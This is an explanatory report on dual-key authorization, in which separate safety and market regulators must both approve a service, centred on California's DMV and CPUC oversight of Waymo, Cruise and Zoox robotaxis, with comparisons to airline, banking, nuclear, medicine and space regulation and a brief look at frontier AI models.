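# Dual-Key Authorization of AI Systems by Separate Safety and Market Regulators

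## What dual-key authorization is

Dual-key authorization is a form of regulation in which a firm may sell a service only after two separate bodies approve it. One body decides whether the system behind the service is safe to operate (the safety approval), and the other decides whether the firm may offer the service to customers (the market approval). The term alludes to a vault that opens only when two people turn two keys.

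California uses dual-key authorization for robotaxis. US airlines, UK banks, US nuclear plants and, in some countries, medicines go through a version of it, though some fit the definition better than others. A government could also apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One regulator would judge whether a model is safe to run, and another would judge the products that firms sell with it.

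### A car that may drive but may not charge

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gives driverless cars safety approval, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also oversees limousines and other hired passenger transport, gives them market approval. On November 21, 2025, the DMV cleared Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, to run its cars without a driver in new parts of Northern and Southern California and to add a new vehicle, the Ojai. The new territory included Sacramento and the whole stretch from Los Angeles to the Mexican border, according to Maxwell's *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (2026). Waymo could then lawfully run driverless cars in these areas, but it could not charge for rides there until CPUC staff gave their own approval almost nine months later, on August 14, 2026, according to the California Public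 Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). About two of those months passed before Waymo applied to the CPUC.

The two agencies were answering different questions. The DMV issues a deployment permit when it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The permit applies only within an operational design domain, meaning the places, road types, speeds, times and weather in which the DMV has approved the vehicle to drive. These limits can be tight. One of the first California permits of this kind for passenger service, issued to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, covered designated parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles per hour (Jin, Lee and Dave, Reuters, September 2021). Cruise too still needed a CPUC permit before it could charge passengers.

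The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) says it checks that the company holds the DMV permit and carries insurance, then reads the company's Passenger Safety Plan. The plan covers matters such as how riders will find the right car, how they can reach a human during the trip, and what staff will do about a hostile person in or near the vehicle. The CPUC does not repeat the DMV's review of the driving.

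A robotaxi company that gives free rides may lack the safety approval as well as the market approval. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* describes the agency's pilot programs, in which a company with only a DMV testing permit may carry passengers but may not charge them. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was offering free rides in San Francisco in September 2026. Waymo in Sacramento had lacked only one of the two keys, but Zoox had neither a DMV deployment permit nor CPUC permission to charge, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026).

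### Systems, firms and services

Regulators use "permit" and "licence" for approvals of quite different things. A system approval covers a machine or design used within stated limits. Waymo had to return to the DMV to add the Ojai, and must return whenever it wants new territory, because the DMV had assessed particular vehicles in a particular domain.

Approval of a firm concerns its people, money and past conduct. Before a US airline can operate, the Department of Transportation must find it "fit, willing, and able" to perform the service, according to the department's *How to Become a Certificated Air Carrier* (2012). To pass this test, the applicant needs key managers, enough funds and an operating proposal, and must have resolved any history of safety violations or consumer fraud, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Evidence of Economic Authority Request* (2022). Engineering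 data about the aircraft would not help a company that failed on those points.

An approval of a service covers what a firm offers, to whom and on what terms. California treats a robotaxi company as a charter-party carrier, defined as anyone who transports people by motor vehicle on a public highway for compensation. That definition appears in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which one of its commissioners proposed in September. The same car carrying groceries instead of passengers falls outside the definition. Nuro, a delivery company, received a DMV deployment permit in 2020 for carrying goods, as Jin and colleagues noted. Because the market approval applies to a kind of service, how a firm labels its activity can determine whether it needs that approval. Regulatory arbitrage is arranging or labelling an activity so that it falls under a lighter rule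 or needs fewer approvals.

Real approvals mix these objects. The DMV issues its permit to a manufacturer, and the CPUC reviews the carrier as well as the ride. The distinction still matters because a regulator can learn little about the company's call centre by examining the car, and nothing about how the car brakes by reading the call-centre plan.

The distinction is even harder to draw for a general-purpose AI model, a single trained program that can write software, tutor a pupil, summarize a contract or operate other programs, depending on what a user asks. Its capability is what someone can get it to do, whether or not anyone is selling it. Commercial use is the sale of access to the model or of a product built on it. One model may underlie thousands of products from companies that its developer has never dealt with.

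A safety regulator can mark a self-driving car's operational design domain on a map. A model that accepts any text has no comparable boundary, so a safety approval would have to be based on its capabilities and safeguards. A market approval would cover something narrower, such as a tutoring service for children or a tool that drafts medical advice. An approval triggered only by a sale would also miss much of a developer's internal use, such as testing, research and coding, even though a dangerous capability is present whether or not the developer sells access. Robotaxis pose a milder version of this problem, because they can hit a pedestrian even with no paying passenger on board. California requires a DMV permit before the car goes on the road at all.

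### Existing regimes

The five regimes below all require two approvals before some kind of sale or payment.

| Regime | Who gives the safety approval | Who gives the market approval | What triggers the market approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| California robotaxis | DMV | CPUC | Charging passengers for rides |
| US airlines | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Office of the Secretary, Department of Transportation | Providing air transportation as a carrier |
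| UK banks | Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), by consenting to the PRA's authorization | Applying to take deposits |
| US nuclear plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | State regulators, under rules that differ by state | Building a plant to supply electricity |
| Medicines in England | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, on behalf of the National Health Service | Asking the health service to pay |

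The airline regime is the closest to California's. One weakness of the example is that the FAA is part of the Department of Transportation, so both approvals come from the same department. Under *14 C.F.R. Subpart A*, an applicant may not take payment or issue tickets until its market approval takes effect, unless the Department authorizes sales earlier.

For a UK bank, "safety" means that the firm will stay solvent. According to the Bank of England's *New Bank Start-up Unit*, the PRA looks at the applicant's safety and soundness, the FCA looks at consumers and the integrity of the financial system, and both consider competition. The bank receives a single authorization, which requires both agencies to agree. Because the agencies are approving a firm, banking is a poor guide to approving a machine, but it is a good guide to what happens when two regulators must decide on the same application.

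The nuclear split has the longest legal history. In 1983 the US Supreme Court held in *Pacific Gas & Elec. v. Energy Resources Comm'n* that Congress had made the federal government responsible for the radiological safety of nuclear plants and left the states to judge need, reliability and cost. The Court upheld California's moratorium on new plants, which was to last until there was a proven way to dispose of high-level waste. A state could therefore refuse a plant that the federal regulator considered safe. How states use that power varies considerably, according to the *Nuclear Regulatory Overview for State Legislatures* (2023).

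Medicines fit the dual-key model least well, because a licensed drug is already legal to sell and the payer decides only whether to buy it with public money. In a country where the public system buys most medicines, a refusal can still deprive the manufacturer of most of its market.

### Arrangements that resemble it

Dual-key authorization requires two approvals for the same sale in the same place. It differs from the common arrangement in which two jurisdictions license the same product, each for its own territory. Zoox, for example, had begun charging riders in Las Vegas while its San Francisco rides were still free, as TechSpot reported. Neither state could permit or block fares in the other. The nuclear case belongs in the table because its two regulators, one federal and one state, must both approve the same plant, and they judge different things about it. California cities may object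 to self-driving cars, but no third approval is needed from them because they have no authority to issue or deny permits, according to SFMTA's *Summary of Regulatory Authority Over Automated Driving in California* (2023), a fact sheet from San Francisco's transport agency.

A single regulator may also license a project in stages. In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) authorized a construction permit for TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The company must still apply to the same regulator for a separate operating licence before the plant can run, according to the NRC's *NRC Issues First Commercial Reactor Construction Approval in 10 Years* (2026). Another public body, Wyoming's Industrial Siting Council, had approved the parts of the project outside the NRC's jurisdiction in January 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower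 construction permit*.

The DMV also works in stages. Its rules of April 2026 require a manufacturer to test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment. Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Staging gives a regulator more evidence before each decision, but it does not bring in anyone with a different mandate, so an agency that overlooks a hazard at one stage may well overlook it at the next.

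Private certifiers add a second organization without adding a second regulator. In the European Union, the maker of a higher-risk medical device pays a notified body, usually a private company, to assess the device before sale. The notified body applies the rules of one regulatory system, and a national authority designates it and can withdraw that designation. Under dual-key authorization, neither regulator depends on the other for its power to refuse.

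### Two expectations about a second approval

People who favour a second approval expect it to catch dangers that the first regulator missed. Any regulator can approve an unsafe system (a false approval) or refuse a safe one (a false refusal). If the DMV wrongly clears a car, another agency might notice the problem before the public starts paying for rides. A second approval is also likely to produce more false refusals, because either regulator can turn down a safe system. The safety benefit depends on both bodies examining the same hazard, or hazards close enough that one can notice what the other missed.

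The opposing expectation is that splitting approval between two regulators leaves nobody responsible. Each regulator can treat the other's approval as reassurance and describe an awkward hazard as the other's responsibility. A hazard or activity that neither examines is a coverage gap. Such gaps may be harder to spot with two regulators, because the existence of each suggests that somebody has checked.

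Waymo's 2026 application contains evidence for both sides. In May, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) asked the company for more detail on how it keeps unaccompanied minors out of its cars and protects riders during operational disruptions. Waymo supplied its procedures two weeks later. A review of driving could easily leave out these questions about passengers. But San Diego's transit agency had also protested that stalled Waymo cars could block streets and trolley tracks, citing a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco. CPUC staff held that the protest was outside their authority and that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on public roads, according to the commission. Staff may have been right about the law, and the DMV may have dealt with the risk, but the CPUC approved the service without ruling on the merits of the transit agency's safety concern.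 The extra questions about minors also don't show that the CPUC stopped anything dangerous, since it approved the application after reading the answers.

Nobody can yet test either expectation on frontier AI, because no frontier AI regime has both approvals in full. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models, but testing is only one part of a safety approval. The evidence therefore has to come from industries that have had two regulators for longer.

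## What each regulator examines

California's two robotaxi approvals have separate origins. The CPUC already regulated hired cars, under the state constitution and the Public Utilities Code, when self-driving cars appeared. The DMV got its role from Senate Bill 1298, which the Legislature passed in 2012 to address self-driving cars. The DMV is concerned with everyone on the road, while the CPUC is concerned mainly with passengers.

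### The two mandates

The DMV's permit requirement comes from section 38750 of the Vehicle Code, which also requires the DMV to write the rules it considers necessary for self-driving cars to operate safely on public roads. The CPUC's power is broader and less specific. Section 5381 of the Public Utilities Code lets it supervise every charter-party carrier and do whatever is "necessary and convenient" to that end. The CPUC says four public interests underlie this power: passenger safety, driver safety, consumer protection and the fitness of the carriers.

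That wording does not clearly prevent the CPUC from asking about pedestrians. In its 2020 Deployment Decision, which set the terms for paid robotaxi rides, the commission chose to focus on passengers because the DMV was already responsible for the roads.

A third regulator, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, sets standards for vehicle design and equipment. A company that wants to leave out the steering wheel may need an exemption from it. As of August 2025, the agency had set no minimum standard for the software that does the driving, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework*. This is a critic's account, since SFCTA, a local agency, had sued the CPUC over Waymo's permit.

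SFCTA's main complaint is that neither state agency had defined how well a car must drive to be approved. The DMV had manufacturers name an operational design domain and certify that their own cars could drive safely within it, but it set no minimum performance standard, such as a maximum crash rate. The CPUC had also declined to set performance targets. The DMV's April 2026 rules have since added requirements for test mileage and a safety case, which give its staff much more to examine, although the mileage requirement doesn't measure how well a car drives.

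The two mandates also overlap. The CPUC requires charter-party carriers to pass a 19-point vehicle inspection, which assumes a human driver. Zoox's purpose-built car has no windshield wipers, rear-view mirrors or speedometer, so the company needed an exemption. In September 2026, CPUC commissioner Matthew Baker proposed that carriers no longer need exemptions for equipment that state and federal law do not require on the vehicle. The CPUC would then follow other agencies' standards on equipment, as it does on driving.

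### What goes into a passenger safety plan

The CPUC's own safety review centres on the Passenger Safety Plan. A company that wants to charge for driverless rides must describe how it will:

- minimize the risks of riding without a driver
- prevent and respond to assault and harassment, if strangers share the car
- respond to unsafe situations inside and outside the vehicle
- teach passengers about the technology and the safety procedures
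- help customers identify, enter and leave the right car safely
- let passengers reach the company during the ride and get a timely, complete answer
- collect, answer and keep comments and complaints
- make all of these measures work for passengers with disabilities

Waymo's 2026 plan illustrates the level of detail. Riders can sound the car's horn to find it and use an on-screen prompt to report an urgent problem. Support staff can send a replacement car when a trip fails. According to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo described three measures to keep out unaccompanied minors: age requirements for accounts, detection inside the vehicle and enforcement of its terms of service.

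Most of these questions would not belong in a review of driving, and human drivers used to handle many of them without a written plan. But a plan only describes procedures. The CPUC can check that a company has a procedure for every item on the list, and ask for more when an answer seems to lack detail, without knowing how often the procedures work.

The CPUC gives the market approval, but its review does not examine the market. In 2026, San Diego's transit agency, which also regulates taxis, objected that Waymo would harm the taxi industry and that local governments should have a say in where robotaxis operate. CPUC staff replied that competition and local control were policy questions for the commission's rulemaking, the separate proceeding in which it writes rules for all carriers. The staff had only to decide whether Waymo's updated plan met the requirements of the 2020 decision.

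### San Francisco's lawsuit

San Francisco tested this division of labour in court. In May 2023 its transport agency objected to a draft approval that, by the agency's account, would let Waymo sell rides throughout the city at all hours with an unlimited fleet (SFMTA, 2023). The CPUC granted the approval on August 10. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that the CPUC promised to engage with the people affected but offered no concrete plan to address the city's concerns, and pointed out that cities could write traffic tickets.

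San Francisco applied to the CPUC for a rehearing and later went to the state Court of Appeal. City Attorney David Chiu argued that the commission had ignored evidence of unsafe driving and had failed in its legal duty "to promote public safety". According to NAMIC, an insurance trade association, he cited "hundreds" of incidents, some involving interference with first responders. At the November 2024 hearing, the city's lawyers said of the approval that "there are no guardrails" (Atkins, 2024, *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval*).

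Three justices ruled for the CPUC on January 14, 2025, in *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission*, in large part because the standard of review favored the commission. Because the state constitution created the commission, courts give its findings a "strong presumption" of correctness and reverse only if "no reasonable person could reach the conclusions it did", according to *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, a summary of the case by the law firm Perkins Coie. The justices therefore had to decide only whether the CPUC's choice was reasonable, not whether it was the best one or whether they would have approved Waymo themselves.

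The main claim was that the CPUC had looked at passengers and neglected everyone else. The court held that the commission could rely on the DMV, which had its own legal duty to ensure road safety, had carried it out, and knew far more about self-driving cars than the CPUC did. The court added that the CPUC had settled its focus on passengers in 2020 and did not have to reopen the question for each company. Perkins Coie says that no party had challenged the 2020 decision, presumably meaning in court, because SFMTA and other city agencies had asked the CPUC to rehear it.

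The city also disputed the CPUC's finding that Waymo had a "good safety record", offering an estimate that self-driving cars crashed more often than average human drivers. The justices rejected the estimate as an "extrapolated number", drawn from a limited data set and not adjusted for factors such as whether the human drivers were in rural areas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025).

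Both objections have a statistical basis. If a fleet has three injury crashes in its first million miles, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true crash rate runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 per million miles. An average for human drivers that includes empty rural roads is also a poor benchmark for a car that drives only in a dense city, where any driver meets more pedestrians and junctions per mile.

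But the city could not easily have produced a much better estimate. SFCTA reported that, as of August 2025, the DMV required no regular data from companies with a deployment permit. The CPUC collected collision and mileage data from them, but it published the first reports under its 2025 rules with heavy redactions because companies had asked for confidentiality. Showing that the first regulator missed a danger requires mileage as well as crash counts, and San Francisco could not get complete figures for either.

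The court accepted the CPUC's evidence on the remaining points. The record contained few incidents involving driverless Waymo cars, and most were relatively minor. Isolated traffic violations did not matter either, because the CPUC refuses or revokes a permit only for "repeated or egregious violations".

### Specialisation, or permission not to look

The judgment can be read as a defence of sensible specialisation. The DMV has the engineers and years of test reports. A second review of the driving by people who know less about it would take time and might add little except false refusals. The DMV has also shown that it will act after granting a permit. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents. A review of Waymo's passenger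 safety plan would not have been the natural way to look for that problem.

San Francisco's less generous reading is that, if the CPUC may rely on the DMV for everything outside the car, it never has to find out whether the DMV examined a particular hazard that someone has raised. The court found that the DMV had met its general duty to oversee road safety, but that finding does not establish that anyone at the DMV had asked how often stalled robotaxis would hold up fire engines, or what rate would be too high.

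The way the CPUC narrowed its review makes this worry more serious. In 2020 it adopted a policy of focusing on passengers. In 2023 it applied that policy to Waymo, and the court later held that the commission did not have to revisit the policy in a permit case. In 2026 its staff told San Diego that the DMV was responsible for road safety and that broader objections belonged in the rulemaking. Each step is defensible on its own, but an objector can go through all of them without getting an answer on the merits.

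The CPUC has considered safety to some extent, however. It made a finding about Waymo's safety record, and in *Resolution TL-19144*, the 2023 approval, it kept the power to modify, suspend or revoke the permission. After power outages began in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, a CPUC judge working on new rules asked companies and others how stopped robotaxis had affected police, fire and other emergency services, according to SFMTA (2026). CPUC staff, who were checking an application against existing rules, later told San Diego that a similar concern was outside their authority.

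The specialisation reading is the better account of the law. The court allowed but did not require the CPUC to rely on the DMV, so the commission could still write its own rule on blocked emergency vehicles. The judgment settles much less about safety. The safety of relying on another regulator depends on how well that regulator has examined the specific hazard, and nobody in the case had to prove that the DMV had examined it.

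### Economic powers and safety purposes

The division is stricter in nuclear power. The second regulator there is a state, and courts strike down state laws that regulate a field Congress has reserved for the federal government, a doctrine called pre-emption. In the 1983 case *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*, two utilities challenged the 1976 law behind California's moratorium on new plants. They argued that making plants wait for a way to dispose of their waste was a safety rule, since radioactivity is the reason people worry about the waste.

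California defended its moratorium on new nuclear plants on economic grounds. A plant with nowhere to send its spent fuel will eventually fill its storage pool and may have to shut down, leaving customers to pay for both the idle plant and replacement electricity. The US Supreme Court accepted this explanation, although it said that a moratorium based on safety concerns would have been invalid. The justices declined to search for the legislators' real motives. They thought a search would be pointless because a state could stop new plants anyway by refusing to certify that it needed the power. They also saw no conflict with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's willingness to keep licensing plants, because the commission's conclusion that plants were safe to build did not make them a good investment.

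A market regulator can therefore act on a safety problem by showing what the problem would cost. This works best when the hazard also raises the cost of electricity, as waste storage does. It works badly for a rare accident whose victims are not customers, because the price of electricity reflects little of the harm. A state regulator that doubted a reactor's cooling system would have to argue that likely repairs and shutdowns made the plant uneconomic, because it could not refuse the plant over the danger itself. The evidence that the plant was uneconomic might be much weaker than the evidence that it was dangerous.

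Courts sometimes examine motives. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down Vermont laws that let the state legislature veto the continued operation of the Vermont Yankee plant. Legislators had talked openly about safety, and the judges did not believe their stated economic reasons. Such scrutiny gives state officials a reason to leave their real concerns out of the record, which prevents anyone from testing whether those concerns are sound.

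The CPUC does not have to disguise its safety concerns. Passenger safety is openly part of its job, and both robotaxi agencies belong to the same state, so pre-emption does not separate them. The CPUC also has an economic tool, because it requires carriers to insure their cars. If it required more cover, insurers would have a reason to charge more for fleets they expected to injure people, including people outside the car. The price would depend on how well insurers could estimate the risk, for which they need the same crash and mileage data that San Francisco lacked.

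### How a gap forms in orbit

In the robotaxi and nuclear cases, someone is legally responsible for each side of the line. Under US space law, a hazard can arise that no regulator is clearly responsible for. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and re-entries, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses satellites' use of radio, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration licenses private satellites that take pictures of the Earth. Congress wrote each power to cover something companies were already doing at the time.

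A company that wants to refuel another firm's satellite, remove debris or mine the Moon will need a launch licence and probably a radio licence. Regulators can grant both without deciding whether the activity itself is acceptable. The FAA reviews payloads before launch, including for risks to public safety and national security, but it has no general power to supervise what they do in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for the "authorization and continuing supervision" of their companies' activities in space, but the United States has not clearly assigned this duty to any agency.

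Regulators have stretched existing powers to cover part of the gap. The FCC uses radio licences to make satellite operators plan for debris, and in 2022 it required satellites in low orbit to come down within five years of finishing their missions. Leaders of the House science committee questioned whether the FCC, which Congress had put in charge of communications, had the authority to do this. Like a state energy regulator with a safety concern, the FCC can act, but only through a power created for another purpose. That power covers satellite debris only because nearly every satellite needs a radio.

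Proposals to fill the rest of the gap have differed on how many regulators to use. In late 2023 the White House proposed dividing new kinds of space activity between the Departments of Commerce and Transportation, while a House bill would have given them to Commerce alone. Neither passed before that Congress ended. In August 2025 a presidential order, *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry*, gave the Commerce Department 150 days, until January 2026, to propose a process for authorizing missions that existing rules do not clearly cover. The department can use such a process to tell companies where to apply, but it cannot gain a new power to refuse missions unless Congress grants it, so a lasting solution probably needs legislation.

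### Looking for empty rows

A table with a row for every hazard can reveal gaps in regulation before an accident happens. The list should come from incident reports, complaints and protests, because a list based on the agencies' legal powers will include only the hazards that an agency is already responsible for. The second column names the body that is required, not merely permitted, to examine each hazard before it approves the service. The third records what the company has to show, because an agency can be responsible for a hazard without ever having set a test for it.

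The table below applies this to California's robotaxis, using the permit rules and disputes described above.

| Hazard | Who must examine it before paid service | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| The car hits a pedestrian | DMV | No unreasonable risk in the approved domain; no numerical limit as of August 2025 |
| The driving software is defective as a vehicle component | No federal body | No federal minimum standard as of August 2025 |
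| A rider gets into the wrong car or meets a hostile person | CPUC | Procedures in the passenger safety plan |
| A child rides alone | CPUC | Procedures to prevent it, which staff requested from Waymo in 2026 |
| An airport pick-up puts riders at risk | CPUC, under its September 2026 proposal | Airport permission and a plan covering airport risks |
| A stopped car blocks a fire engine or trolley | DMV, as part of road safety | No minimum performance standard as of August 2025 |
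| Many cars stop at once in a power outage | DMV for the road, CPUC for riders | Rider procedures, which staff requested from Waymo in 2026 |
| Taxi drivers lose income | Nobody, in the permit review | Nothing |

Few rows are completely empty, and an empty one is not always a mistake. The CPUC deliberately keeps taxi drivers' income out of permit reviews, and the DMV examines the driving that federal standards leave out. Rows that name an agency in the second column but give no clear test in the third deserve more suspicion. For example, the DMV is the agency responsible for a blocked fire engine, so it is easy to assume that a company has had to meet some standard.

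SFCTA's proposal would fill in much of the third column. It divides deployment into five stages, from testing with a safety driver to full commercial service, and lets a company advance only if it stays within set limits on collisions, blocked first responders, unplanned stops and vehicles that someone has to retrieve. The state had not adopted the proposal when SFCTA's board approved it in September 2025.

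California has since adopted a rule against one of these failures, penalizing companies whose robotaxis block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. The fine gives companies a reason to move their cars, but it applies after first responders have already been delayed. The 30-minute threshold also excludes many of the delays that would matter most in a fire.

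The power-outage row has a different weakness, which is that two agencies divide the responsibility by who might be hurt. The CPUC asks what happens to the rider in a stalled car, and the DMV is responsible for the street around it. A company could satisfy both agencies and still have too few people to help its riders and clear the streets at the same time. To catch that shortage, one of the agencies would have to ask for a single plan covering the whole event.

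## How the two approvals are ordered, suspended and restored

In California, a robotaxi company needs a DMV permit before it can apply to the CPUC. If the DMV suspends the permit, the company loses its CPUC authority at the same moment. The rules are much less clear about how the company gets that authority back.

### From first test to first fare

The DMV issues a separate permit for each of its two testing stages and another for deployment. To carry passengers, a company also needs a charter-party carrier permit from the CPUC, which it must renew every three years, and a place in one of the CPUC's four programs for self-driving cars. The CPUC created the pilot programs in 2018 and the deployment programs two years later, in its *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020), the Deployment Decision mentioned earlier.

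| CPUC program | Safety driver in the car | Company may charge | DMV permit required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered Pilot | Yes | No | Testing with a driver |
| Driverless Pilot | No | No | Driverless testing |
| Drivered Deployment | Yes | Yes | Deployment |
| Driverless Deployment | No | Yes | Deployment |

A company can progress faster with one agency than with the other. Nuro received a DMV permit for driverless testing in April 2026, and the CPUC later let it carry passengers with a safety driver, according to Future Transport-News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*. Nuro could therefore test driverless cars without passengers, but it could not carry passengers in them or charge for any rides.

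In November 2022, the DMV cleared Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. That same week, the CPUC admitted Waymo only to the Driverless Pilot, so the rides had to be free, according to techyes' *Waymo provide fully driverless rides san francisco california* (2022). Waymo applied to the CPUC the following month for the last permission it needed.

New entrants must also sign the CPUC's "30-day attestation" that their cars have gained experience on California roads since the DMV let them start testing. The CPUC wanted the fleet that would carry passengers to have driven in the state first. Companies that plan to run without a driver must also write a passenger safety plan.

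A company applies to the Driverless Deployment program by advice letter, a type of filing that the CPUC adapted from its regulation of utilities. The first application is a Tier 3 letter. Staff review it and draft a resolution, which the commissioners vote on. If the company later wants to make a change that would "materially affect the approaches" in its passenger safety plan, it files a Tier 2 letter, which staff can approve themselves. They are supposed to decide only "as a technical matter" whether the change is within what the commissioners have already authorized. Expanding the operational design domain requires a Tier 2 letter.

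Anyone may protest a letter within 20 days, but only on certain grounds, such as faulty notice, a conflict with the law, or a material error or omission in the company's data. Protesters cannot reopen a policy that the commissioners have settled, which is why San Diego's transit agency got no ruling on its objections in 2026.

### Waymo's four letters

Waymo has been through this process four times. The dates come from the California Public Utilities Commission, except the month of the first DMV approval, which comes from techyes.

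| What Waymo asked to add | DMV approval | Filed with CPUC | CPUC approval | Days from filing to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paid driverless service, in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | November 2022 | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
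| More of Northern and Southern California, and the Ojai vehicle | November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 |

The commissioners had to vote on the first letter, so its 241 days can't fairly be compared with the times for the other three. Staff handled those three under the same Tier 2 procedure, yet the 2026 letter took more than three and a half times as long as the one before it.

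Waiting for Waymo accounted for little of the extra time. Protests closed on February 17, and Waymo replied to them a week later. Staff asked for more information on May 1, 93 days after the filing, and Waymo supplied it 14 days later, on May 15. The approval took another 91 days, although the second protest period closed on May 28 with no protests.

Staff did not explain either of the long waits in their approval letter. The letter covered more than earlier ones because it included both a large new territory and a new vehicle. The May request was about children riding alone and large-scale disruptions, and the CPUC was considering new rules on both at the time. Staff may have wanted to avoid approving something the commissioners were about to change.

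*Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (Campbell, 2026) reported that staff suspended the request for a time during the review. According to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*, staff commonly suspend a letter to get more time to review it, and the suspension does not affect the company's existing authority. Waymo could keep charging riders in the areas where it already had approval.

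The commissioners can review a staff approval. Several protesters asked them to review the March 2024 approval, and the commissioners upheld it on June 20, 111 days after staff granted it.

### Restarting after a suspension

If the DMV suspends or revokes a company's permit, the company's CPUC authority stops automatically. This suits an emergency because the CPUC doesn't have to vote or assess the cars first.

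The CPUC's decisions differ on how a suspended company can resume service. Under the 2018 decision, which covers the pilot programs, the CPUC must determine that the company can safely resume after the DMV has restored its permit. Under the 2020 decision, which covers paid service, the CPUC's permit is "not reinstated until" the DMV has restored its own. Both require the DMV to act first, but the 2020 wording leaves open whether the DMV's approval is enough. Read literally, the decisions require a second safety check before free rides resume but may not require one before paid rides do.

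The question became practical in 2023, when the DMV suspended Cruise. The CPUC (2025) opened a new rulemaking on August 28, 2025, to address issues left over from the previous one, including restarts. Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed an answer in the Track 1A decision on September 4, 2026.

Under Baker's proposal, a restart would go as follows:

1. The DMV restores its permit.
2. The company sends CPUC staff proof of this, along with enough information to show that it has resolved the problem behind the suspension.
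3. Staff may restore the CPUC authority once they determine that the company meets the CPUC's requirements.
4. If the company's fix materially changes its passenger safety plan for paid driverless rides, it must also file a Tier 2 letter.
5. Staff may send the case to the commissioners if it raises a new policy or legal issue, an unresolved dispute about important facts, or another question that calls for the commissioners' discretion.

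According to the California Public Utilities Commission, the companies and the cities had wanted different rules for restarts after a suspension. Waymo wanted staff to handle restarts in all four programs. Zoox wanted restarts to be automatic when the suspension had nothing to do with passenger safety, with only "systemic issues" in paid service going to the commissioners. Volkswagen asked for an updated safety plan every time, which Waymo considered unnecessary.

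San Francisco's transport agency and its airport wanted staff to be able to restore only permits for free rides with a safety driver, and only if the suspension had not involved safety or a company misleading customers or the CPUC. Local branches of the Service Employees International Union wanted state and local agencies to approve each restart. The California Airports Council asked that any company returning to a pilot program have a safety driver in its cars.

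Baker's position was close to Waymo's. His test for the company's evidence is nearly the one Waymo had suggested, and staff would make most of the decisions. But he did not make restarts automatic, because the DMV's decision to restore a permit does not show whether the company's fix has changed how the company looks after passengers. For example, a company might respond to a series of crashes by making its cars pull over more often, which might satisfy the DMV but leave more riders stranded at the roadside.

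Baker's proposal sets no deadline for staff to decide and does not make clear how deeply they should look into the original problem. If the problem was a fault in the driving, staff might reasonably accept the DMV's decision as proof that it was fixed, and the second check would then cover little beyond the safety plan. The drafting is also inconsistent. The order would apply to every self-driving carrier, but the legal conclusion supporting it mentions only the pilots and Drivered Deployment. It omits Driverless Deployment, the program under which Waymo charges for its rides.

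### Changes to the operational design domain

Track 1A also covers ordinary changes to where and when the cars may drive. Baker kept the existing distinction, under which a company in the Driverless Pilot has to tell the CPUC about a change within one business day, while a company in Driverless Deployment has to file a Tier 2 letter and wait.

Baker did propose more public disclosure. The CPUC made public only the Driverless Deployment domains. Companies in the Driverless Pilot and Drivered Deployment programs would have to submit a map of where their cars may operate, a list of the cities and counties, and the permitted hours, weather, road types and speeds. They would update this information within one business day of a DMV-approved change, and could start driving without waiting for the CPUC to post it. Cities and airports had asked for more openness. The companies had said that the DMV's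 records were enough, and Tesla argued that the details included trade secrets. Baker required only the general limits and left the underlying technical information confidential.

Baker sided with the companies on the 30-day attestation, proposing that a change of domain alone should never require a new one. The Los Angeles transport department had wanted a new attestation for certain changes, such as adding freeways, and SFCTA had wanted one for any change that materially affected the safety plan. Waymo replied that the CPUC had created the requirement so that a new fleet would get some road experience, which a company already carrying passengers has, and Baker agreed.

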